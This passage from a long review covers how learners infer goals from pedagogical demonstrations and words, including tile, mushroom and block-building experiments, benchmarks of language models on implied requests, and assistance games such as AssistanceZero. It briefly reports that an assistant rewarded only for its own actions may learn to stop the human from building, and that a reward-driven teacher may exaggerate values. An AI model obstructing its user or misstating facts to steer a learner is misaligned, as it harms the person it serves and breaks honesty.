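Ho and colleagues applied the new model to data from the coloured-tile task. The demonstrators seem to be the same 58 people whose data the 2016 paper analysed, so this was probably not a replication. The researchers also showed the recorded paths to new participants and asked which colours were safe. They told half of these observers, but not the rest, that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

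Most of the benefit came from what the teacher did rather than how the learner interpreted it. Watching someone show a task instead of just doing it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while knowing that the person was trying to communicate multiplied them by only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the first effect raises accuracy to 86% and the second to 82%.

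Another experiment looked at how people show the effects of actions. Players crossed a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes moved the player two squares instead of one, 75% of the time if the jumpers were strong and 25% if they were weak. Forty-one people had to show a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and they won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer. Another 39 people just played.

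Participants who were showing the task jumped more often than those just doing it, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Suppose a player can jump over a red tile or take a detour of four extra steps. Jumping loses 2.5 points on average with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones, so a sensible player jumps only if the jumpers are strong. If such a player jumps 90% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones, the attempt alone favours strong jumpers by 9 to 1. A jump is three times as likely to fail with weak jumpers, so an observer who considered only a failed outcome would conclude that the jumpers were weak. Taking the attempt into account as well, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of strong jumpers.

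A teacher has no reason to take unnecessary risks like this unless the observer can work out what the teacher expected to happen. The risky jumps are therefore good evidence that people plan their actions by taking into account an observer who reasons about intentions. However, even for people who were just playing, the full model fit significantly better than a model without communication, though by a much smaller margin.

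In a follow-up with 320 observers, the odds of a correct answer were more than twice as high when the demonstrator was showing the task rather than just doing it. Telling observers that their partner was trying to communicate made no detectable difference.

### Simulated teachers and learners

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tried similar ideas with simulated robot arms that move three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is farther away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. A teacher who moves the blue block over to the green one also brings it close to the red one, so the goal is unclear. Moving the green block to the blue one avoids this.

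The pedagogical teacher learns to show its goal by testing itself. After reaching a goal in training, it tries to infer that goal from its own movements, using Bayes' rule with its own policy as the model of how an agent acts. It gets an extra reward if it infers the goal correctly. When two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher without this training. The pragmatic learner trains the same way on its own movements, which makes its policy more useful for inferring the teacher's goals.

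The table shows the results with 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals. The last column is the product of the other two and is a measure of overall success.

| Teacher and learner | Learner infers the goal | Learner can reach the goal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 31% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 50% | 63% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 85% | 0.52 |
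| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 89% | 0.62 |

With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the combined score rose only from 0.70 to 0.82, because even a literal learner can work out ambiguous goals if it sees enough examples.

"Pragmatic" means something different here than in Ho and colleagues' work. As Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out, neither agent has a model of the other. The learner does not assume that the teacher is trying to inform it, which may be why it also did well with an ordinary teacher. But it relies on the two robots being similar enough that its own policy is a good guide to the teacher's. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right, so the learner did not have to rely on the demonstrations alone.

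In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a learner that reasons about the teacher's choice. In each round, the teacher picks one training example from a small batch, and the learner compares it with the examples the teacher passed over. The learner then adjusts its parameters to fit the chosen example and so that the teacher's choice makes more sense given those parameters. A number β sets how deliberate the learner assumes the choice is, and at β = 0 it learns in the ordinary way. Yuan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, their learner improves faster than an ordinary one, but the teacher in their framework does select helpful examples.

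### When the teacher is not teaching

A pragmatic learner can draw badly wrong conclusions if the person it watches is just doing a task and not trying to teach. Suppose a pragmatic robot assumes that people always walk on the grass when it is fine to do so. If it sees someone take the pavement for no particular reason, it concludes with certainty that the grass is off limits. A literal robot makes the opposite mistake when the person is teaching, because it still assigns a one-third probability to the grass being fine when it could have ruled this out.

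The table compares these mistakes by the average squared error in the robot's probability that the grass is fine, assuming the grass is fine half the time.

| | Person is just walking | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.25 | 0 |

Misreading a teacher literally costs much less than misreading an ordinary walker as a teacher. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff U. Write H₀ for a person who just acts and R₀ for the literal robot, which responds as well as possible to H₀. H₁ is a person who adapts to R₀ in order to teach it, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which responds as well as possible to H₁. Then

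U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teacher. The second holds because teaching the literal robot works at least as well as just acting in front of it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for someone who just acts. All three hold even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as teaching does no worse than just acting.

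The proof compares the two mistakes, but whether the literal assumption is best also depends on how many people are teaching. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot has the smaller average error if more than 60% of people are teaching. A robot could also allow for both possibilities. If exactly 60% are teaching, either fixed assumption gives an average error of 0.1, while a robot that knows this proportion and uses it in Bayes' rule gets 0.083.

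Milli and Dragan then tested robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the proof implies. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage with these people, as it did with simulated teachers.

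Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model described only 70% of these participants better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model of teaching and doing, which predicted people's actions much better, did not improve its estimates of the rewards.

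This is possible because a model can predict behaviour well and still be worse for inferring its causes. In Milli and Dragan's example, there are two possible causes and three signals. Two of the signals each point to a single cause, and only the remaining one is ambiguous. One model predicts the signals four times better overall, because it gets the frequency of an unambiguous signal right. The other is wrong about that frequency, which does no harm because the signal identifies its cause anyway. But it is better at judging which cause usually lies behind the ambiguous signal, so it gives the true causes a higher probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the higher figure, which would reverse the result.)

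The evidence on pragmatic learners is mixed. Ho and colleagues' simulated pragmatic observers, like their human ones, gained a little on the same task. Milli and Dragan measured success only by whether the robot's best guess among the eight reward functions was right, while Ho and colleagues scored beliefs about each colour separately. In both studies, though, the possible gain from reading the teacher pragmatically was small. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach.

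### Children and the toy with four functions

Young children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up and play notes, and it had a hidden mirror. In one condition, an adult said she would show the child how the toy worked, made it squeak, and left the child to play. In the other three, she either was called away right after the same demonstration, seemed to discover the squeak by accident, or showed no function.

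| What the adult did | Kinds of action the child tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak but broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Seemed to find the squeak by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| Showed no function | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Suppose a child thinks the toy has a 50% chance of doing something besides squeak, and that a helpful adult who knew about this other function would demonstrate it 90% of the time. If the adult shows only the squeak, the probability of another function falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.09. The pragmatic learner in the pavement example makes the same inference. If the adult has just discovered the squeak by accident, or has to leave early, the demonstration doesn't give the child this reason to think the toy does nothing else.

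The children reasoned sensibly, but the adult was deliberately hiding three functions. Like the pragmatic robot watching an ordinary walker, they learned from someone who was not choosing evidence the way they assumed.

In a second experiment with 64 children, some only overheard the lesson. Those who overheard an adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children who had the lesson themselves. The effect therefore did not require direct eye contact with the learner. Those who overheard the same lesson given to a parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that children expect a lesson for another child to suit their own knowledge, but do not expect this of a lesson for an adult. The children may instead have paid less attention when the adult was teaching their parent, although they learned the squeak equally well.

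Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated part of this work with 148 preschoolers and a new toy. Children again tried fewer kinds of action after an adult taught them a function, 4.44 on average compared with about 6 after an interrupted demonstration. In a new condition, children found a function themselves, and the adult then told them that this was how to play with the toy. These children spent 53% of their time on that function, compared with 52% after a demonstration. But they tried 5.75 kinds of action, not detectably fewer than children who played without instruction.

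One possible reason is that the adult had not chosen which function the child would find, so the choice gave the child no hint about what else the toy could do. But the experiment may overstate the difference, because the researchers replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function by themselves, which left keener explorers in the conditions that required it. And when the researchers pooled the conditions, teaching reduced the variety of actions from 6.12 kinds to 5.09.

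### Copying the odd parts

Teaching can also lead children to copy actions that seem pointless. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, an adult switched on a lamp with her forehead. Infants copied this more often if her hands were free than if she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. They seemed to reason that someone with free hands must have a purpose in using her head, which is why psychologists call this rational imitation.

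Later work suggests that communication matters too. Zsoldos and Király describe a 2013 study in which children were more likely to use their heads to turn on the lamp if the adult had addressed them during the demonstration. Otherwise, they tended to turn it on without using their heads. A literal learner can dismiss an inefficient movement as noise, but a pragmatic learner has to explain why a teacher would include it and may conclude that it is important.

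Ho and colleagues use this idea to explain a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman. Four-year-olds watched an adult who was tidying up place a block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. The adult either said "Look, watch this" first, placed the block without addressing the child, or dropped it on the clips by accident. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic, and they tried harder to pick up paper clips with them if the adult had said "Look, watch this" than in the other two cases. All the children had seen the clips stick, but they treated this as a fact about all such blocks mainly when the adult had pointed it out. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

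Over-imitation, in which children copy steps that do nothing useful, is harder to interpret. In studies that Zsoldos and Király cite, children kept using an inefficient method that an adult had taught them, even after seeing a better one in a setting without teaching. They may have thought the extra steps helped in some hidden way. Or they may have known the steps were unnecessary but taken them as the proper way to use the object, much as people follow table manners. In that case they had correctly learned a rule about behaviour, even though following it slowed them down.

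## Telling: instructions and descriptions in words

A child who watches an adult take an unnecessary step has to guess whether the step matters, but the adult could tell the child in a sentence. Words can also refer to absent things, so a teacher can warn a learner about a poisonous mushroom before either of them comes across one.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this with a game about picking mushrooms. A mushroom is green, red or blue, and spotted, solid or striped, which makes nine kinds. Green adds 2 points to its value and blue takes away 2. Spots add 1, stripes take away 1, and red and solid make no difference. Only the teacher knows these numbers. The learner picks one mushroom from each patch of three.

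The teacher can send one message, either an instruction or a description. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to take, such as the spotted red one. A literal learner takes a mushroom of that kind if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of a feature, such as "spots are worth 1". A literal learner believes this, remains uncertain about the other features, and usually takes the mushroom it expects to be worth the most.

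### How far ahead the teacher looks

Suppose the learner is at a patch with a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). "Take the spotted red one" gets the best result here, but that kind grows in only a third of patches. In the others the learner has to guess, so with this instruction it earns an average of 0.25 per later patch. "Green is worth 2" doesn't help here, because none of the mushrooms are green. But about three-quarters of patches have a green mushroom, and with this message the learner earns an average of about 1.28 per later patch.

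In the model, the teacher gives each message u the score

U(u) = (1/H) U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) U_future(u)

U_present is the reward the learner can expect in the visible patch, and U_future is the average over the patches it might visit later. H is the speaker's horizon, the number of patches the teacher has in mind, counting the visible one. The teacher then chooses a message Boltzmann-rationally, with U in place of Q. For the patch above, the scores are:

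| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 possible first patches and found the same pattern. With a horizon of one, learners given instructions earned 1.75 on average, the maximum possible. Learners given descriptions did almost as well, because a single feature often picks out the best of three mushrooms. Instructions have a bigger advantage when there are more mushrooms. At longer horizons, descriptions did better than instructions.

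This teacher cares about how much the learner earns, not about telling the truth, so it may exaggerate and say that spots are worth 2. This makes the learner even more likely to take the spotted mushroom.

### Inferring the horizon

A pragmatic learner infers which values would have led the teacher to give an instruction, while a literal learner learns nothing from the instruction that it can use in other situations. For example, if the teacher says to take the spotted red mushroom rather than the striped red one, a pragmatic learner can infer that spots are probably better than stripes.

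How far a learner should take this depends on the horizon, meaning how many patches the teacher had in mind. A learner that overestimates the horizon may conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, when the teacher meant only that this one was the best of three. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a shorter account of the model, Sumers and colleagues simulated this mistake and found that the pragmatic learner did worse than the literal one.

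Their solution is to infer the values w and the horizon together:

P(w | s, u) ∝ P(w) Σ P(u | w, s, H) P(H)

The sum runs over the possible horizons, and s is the visible patch. The kind of message is also evidence about the horizon H. An instruction suggests that the teacher was thinking about this patch, so the learner generalises cautiously, while a description suggests a longer horizon.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing an instruction or a description from menus, and got no feedback. Every tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see, then zero, one or three unknown patches. The guides favoured instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both. They also regularly chose a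 true description when an exaggerated one would have earned more.

The researchers then gave the 2,772 messages to simulated learners and calculated how much each would earn per later patch, where guessing earns 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75.

| Learner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, with one of two fixed horizons | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, told the true horizon | 0.93 |
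| Pragmatic, inferring the horizon | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement came from reading the messages pragmatically, mainly the instructions. Inferring the horizon added only 0.03 to the score of the better fixed assumption. Even that may slightly overstate the gain, because the researchers set the teacher's noise level to the value that worked best for the last two learners in the table. The main benefit of inferring the horizon is that the learner doesn't risk picking the wrong fixed one. The learner that inferred the horizon even did slightly better than one that knew it, presumably because real guides did not follow the formula exactly.

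The messages also helped learners that went on to learn from rewards. Over 25 choices, a learner without a message fell 12.14 points short of perfect play, compared with 10.23 for the literal learner and 9.55 for the one that inferred the horizon.

### A red triangle, a blue square or a red circle

Pragmatic inference from words is easier to follow in a smaller game from John Wentworth's *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020). Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, with equal probability, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Bob knows these are her options.

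If Bob takes the messages literally, "round" means the circle, "red" leaves the triangle and the circle with probability 1/2 each, and "not a pipe" leaves all three objects with probability 1/3 each.

Now suppose Alice chooses each message with a probability proportional to the probability a literal Bob would assign to the right object after hearing it. This is the rule for pedagogical demonstrations with α = 1, applied to sentences. If she has the triangle, "red" scores 1/2 and "not a pipe" scores 1/3, so she says "red" 3/5 of the time. If she has the circle, those two messages have the same scores but a third message scores 1, so she says "red" 3/11 of the time.

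| Alice's object | "Round" | "Red" | "Not a pipe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Red circle | 6/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A pragmatic Bob who hears "red" applies Bayes' rule to that column. The probability of the triangle is (3/5) / (3/5 + 3/11) = 11/16, or about 0.69, because Alice would usually have said "round" if she had the circle. "Not a pipe" is true of everything she might have, but hearing it raises his probability for the square from 1/3 to 0.63.

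In Wentworth's version, Alice always sends the single best message, so "red" means the triangle for certain and "not a pipe" means the square. This is more efficient than the proportional rule but more fragile. If Alice actually followed the proportional rule, a Bob who expected the best message every time would misinterpret "red" 5 times out of 16, and he would be certain each time.

Frank and Goodman (2012) studied a similar game with people. They showed three objects and asked 206 participants which word they would use for one of them, and asked 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. Their model multiplied how noticeable each object was by how likely a speaker was to choose that word for it, and its predictions were close to the average bets.

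### Requests as evidence

Wentworth proposed that an AI system should treat human requests the way Bob treats Alice's messages. When someone says "I want X", the system would infer what the person probably wants from their choice of those words. It could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and so detect where the program differs from what they intended. If the code and the system's model of people started out close enough to correct, the system would correct the remaining errors.

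Wentworth wrote that the idea solved almost none of the core problems of AI alignment. Real people do not think through many layers of implication, so the system needs a model of how they actually choose words. It also needs some way to connect those words to what people value, which he considered the biggest obstacle. Even ideal players may have more than one code to choose from. If both of Alice's possible objects were red and round, "red" could stand for either one, as long as Bob knew which.

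One commenter replied that this was largely an existing approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, with a human who chooses words to inform the system. On this view, the hard part is still getting the system to draw the right conclusions from people who are often irrational. Another point in the discussion was that a system that can revise everything has no fixed assumptions to fall back on if it starts too far from the truth.

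How closely a learner's model of the teacher must match the real teacher is an empirical question, and the mushroom game offers a little evidence. With real guides, even the learners that assumed a fixed horizon did better than the literal learner. In the simulation, a pragmatic learner that assumed too long a horizon did worse than the literal one. So a pragmatic learner can tolerate some errors about the teacher. But the game has only nine mushrooms and a list of permitted messages, and human requests aren't limited in these ways.

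### When the teacher cannot see what the learner sees

The word "spotted" helps only if teacher and learner can both see spots. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how much this matters. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles had positive values, squares had negative values and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined the size of the gain or loss. The learner could see the shapes and colours but not the values. Every teacher could see the values, and half could also see the shapes and colours. Between rounds, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched.

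The table shows the average total score after ten rounds, for 164 pairs.

| Teaching method | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't help on average. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which was no use in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see the shapes and colours, because a teacher who collects the valuable objects shows the learner which ones they are without knowing what they look like.

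Words taught more precisely than demonstrations when teachers could name the features. Only learners with such teachers weighted the best combination of shape and colour correctly. Learners who watched demonstrations were better at learning that circles in general were good.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the rule that teachers had to convey. Objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled or hollow, and the rule determined whether each was worth 1 or −1. The simplest rules depended on one feature, while harder ones combined several, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Among 208 pairs, learners did worse with harder rules, but their scores fell less when the teacher used words rather than demonstrations. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on rules that were too simple, though the evidence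 for this was weak.

A second experiment with 284 pairs again hid the features from some teachers, which severely impaired teaching with words but did not affect teaching by demonstration. Teachers could still convey the information in words, and one typed out the value of every object in every round, but most found this too laborious.

In this experiment, people who taught the harder of the two rules by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. When teachers used words, they and their learners agreed about the difficulty. Learners who see a demonstration have to work out the rule themselves, whereas a teacher who uses words has to put the rule into a form the learner can use.

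The comparison may slightly understate the value of demonstrations. Three-quarters of them earned the highest possible score, so most of these teachers were playing well rather than choosing moves to be informative. People did choose informative moves in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile task. Deliberately informative demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

### Teachers that invent their own language

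People already share a language when they play these games, which gives words an initial advantage. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks from scratch. The teacher network was given the value of every colour and shape. It could send up to ten symbols with no preset meaning, or two examples of a choice among three objects. The student network's task was to choose the best of three new objects.

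With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than symbols in worlds the networks had not trained on. As the number of colours and shapes rose to six, demonstrations worked less well and symbols began to outperform them. Yu and colleagues predict that people, too, may do better with demonstrations for very simple tasks. But three colours and three shapes allow only 36 possible worlds, compared with 518,400 for six of each, and the networks using symbols had overfitted to the few they trained on. Symbols may have done worse because there were too few worlds to train on, not because the task was simple.

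The researchers also cut the share of possible worlds used in training. At 5%, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught with symbols still did much better. The teacher in one pair that used symbols sent only two different messages, so each must have been a rough summary that fitted many worlds. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a less competent teacher, but the two networks trained together, so the student also had less experience.

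A teacher can also combine words with a demonstration. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses words to narrow down the reward functions that fit a demonstration. If the demonstrated movement swings wide around a table with a laptop on it, the instruction "Stay away from my laptop" identifies which feature matters, and the demonstration shows the robot how to move.

### Goals that people leave unsaid

People often imply what they want without naming an action or a value. Someone who says "My phone is out of battery" wants it on the charger. Several recent benchmarks test whether language models and robots can infer such goals, and unstated requirements make tasks much harder for them. In the shopping tasks of *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models' average accuracy fell from 51.8% with at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. *Implicit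 Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests that looked simple but had unstated constraints, such as privacy, that a model could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

In *IntentionNav* (2026), a simulated agent had to find an object that the instruction only implied, and it stopped within two metres of the target 28.0% of the time. Naming the object raised this to only 44.8%, so working out what to look for was only part of the difficulty. *Robobench* (2025) found no consistent gain from telling three leading models to work out the person's intent before answering.

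Training can help robots act on requests that only imply a goal. *IntentionVLA* (2025) describes a robot trained on both implied and stated goals. It succeeded in 45% of trials when the person implied the goal and 48.3% when the person stated it, a difference of two trials in 60. Other robot models scored below 20% on implied goals. But these tasks were similar to the ones it had trained on, and a robot that sees a phone beside a charger may be able to guess the task without the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) shows that this concern is real. Four robot policies still completed between 49% and 82% of the tasks in one benchmark when researchers put a random noun into the instructions.

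The most informative of these studies, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models notice when their inferences go wrong. Models built block structures for two speakers, who each gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or a number. A typical one was to stack three green blocks and then build "a yellow stack" beside them, without giving its height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack is as high as the green one. Inferences of this kind were always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but right only four times out of 12 for the other, Literal Lisa. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

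All three models made the natural inference without any examples. With Pia, GPT-5.1 made it 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.8%. The models also became less confident with Lisa, but only when she left something out. On a scale from 1 to 4, confidence fell by 0.6 for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude.

In a second version, the models could ask one question per structure. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took away 5. Asking raises the expected score if the natural inference is less than 75% likely to be right. A model that had learned both speakers' habits would ask Lisa 12 questions and Pia none.

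| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models adapted much. Under the game's scoring, these figures give Claude about 225 points per session, GPT-5.1 184 and Gemini 166. Perfect adaptation from the start would earn 340. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1, but it lost more points than it gained by questioning Pia when it could have inferred her meaning. The averages appear to come from only four sessions per model, and newer models may do better.

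People adapted more, although their version of the game gave them no answers. The 40 who asked any questions did so in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's.

The models' lower confidence with Lisa suggests that they had information about her that they did not use when deciding whether to ask. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar gap in six language models. Simple classifiers called probes, trained on the models' internal activity to detect whether a user was implicitly asking for recognition or a critical evaluation, scored between 0.87 and 0.95. A classifier that used only the words in the message scored 0.65. The models' replies reflected the user's intent less reliably than the probes did.

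## A building assistant that infers what its user is building

An assistant helping someone build a house can learn the design from the blocks the builder lays, even if the builder never explains it. If the assistant waits until it is certain of the design, there will be nothing left to do, so it has to start while it is still guessing, and the builder will react to its mistakes.

### A shared score that depends on one player's wishes

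*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this kind of situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a human and a robot. It resembles an MDP, but both players act, and the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Both players know at the start how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the actual value. They see each other's actions and receive the same reward.

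In ordinary IRL, the robot watches people before it acts. If it adopted the reward function it inferred, a robot that watched people in the morning might start trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal from the start is to maximise the human's reward, even though it doesn't yet know what that reward is. It can act before it is sure, and the human has a reason to help it learn. Fern and colleagues had studied a similar model in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment, which left out this reason to teach.

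Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out when giving up some reward to inform the robot leads to more reward overall. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the items they make and gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes. In the best joint plan, the person makes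 one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The researchers also simulated a robot that learned by maximum entropy IRL on a grid, using 500 random reward functions. It did better with demonstrations chosen to be informative than with demonstrations that earned the most reward. With informative demonstrations, it did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise, because a robot learns nothing if it assumes demonstrations are pure noise, and many reward functions predict the same route if it assumes they are perfect.

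### Turning two players into one planner

Games between players with different information are usually extremely hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one reduces to a POMDP. They introduce an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human's action then reveals something about θ, and the coordinator updates its belief. The POMDP's hidden state is just the state of the world plus θ, so the robot can act optimally from the current state and its belief about θ, without the whole history.

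The resulting POMDP can still be very large. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step. The reduction also assumes that the players can agree on their rules in advance, which a robot and its user usually can't do.

A designer can instead assume a fixed model of how the human acts. The human then becomes part of the environment, and the robot faces a POMDP in which it chooses only its own actions.

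### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The building area is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the design. Both the human and the assistant can move around, place blocks and break them, but they can't talk.

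An action that brings the building closer to the design earns 1 point, and one that takes it further away loses 1. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, require little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations requires much more. The designs were houses that people had built for an earlier project, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them out of training to use in the tests.

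The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong, so the assistant mainly learned to do nothing. It did slightly better when they removed its memory, rewarded it only for its own actions and added a training task that encouraged correct placements. But they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions may have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

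### Predicting the design and planning ahead

AssistanceZero learns to predict the design separately from learning what to do. Its neural network receives the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at every location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the human might take next;
- the total reward still to come;
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action.

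The assistant uses the first output to estimate the reward for an action by averaging over possible designs:

R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) P(θ | h)

Here h is the history. If the network gives a location a 0.8 probability of holding a brick, placing one there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should usually wait or work elsewhere. The assistant doesn't have to list all the designs, because the score is a sum over locations and each location needs only ten probabilities.

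To plan further ahead, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses to play chess and Go. It simulates one of its own actions, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities, works out the resulting building and repeats. It explores promising actions more often. During training, the network learns to suggest the actions the search favoured and to predict the true design and the human's actions. When the assistant helps with a new house, it has access only to the history.

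The table shows results from 1,000 test games with a simulated human trained by behavioural cloning.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's placing and breaking actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well without the search, so the search was useful mainly for training. In a separate test, a version without memory contributed nothing to the house.

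### Modelling the builder

The assistant can practise only with a simulated human, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several. Two learned by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. Others used behavioural cloning on 18 recorded games by five people, with half of the games played alongside a human assistant. A third kind, called piKL, used tree search to look for rewarding actions but stayed close to what the clone would do. The table shows the versions of the clone and piKL based on all 18 games. Lower prediction error (cross-entropy) means the model assigned a higher probability to what real people did when building alone.

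| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The reward-trained builders worked much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The clone predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated, as they do in driving models trained by imitation. piKL predicted people's actions nearly as well as the clone and built at about human speed. The researchers had chosen the balance between search and imitation partly to match that speed, so the match is not independent evidence that the model is right.

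They then used piKL as the simulated human to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained by imitation. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action, and it acted only when it was confident. Like the clone in front of the two doors, it lacked information that the builder it copied had, because it couldn't see the design. The other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant, who couldn't see the design either.

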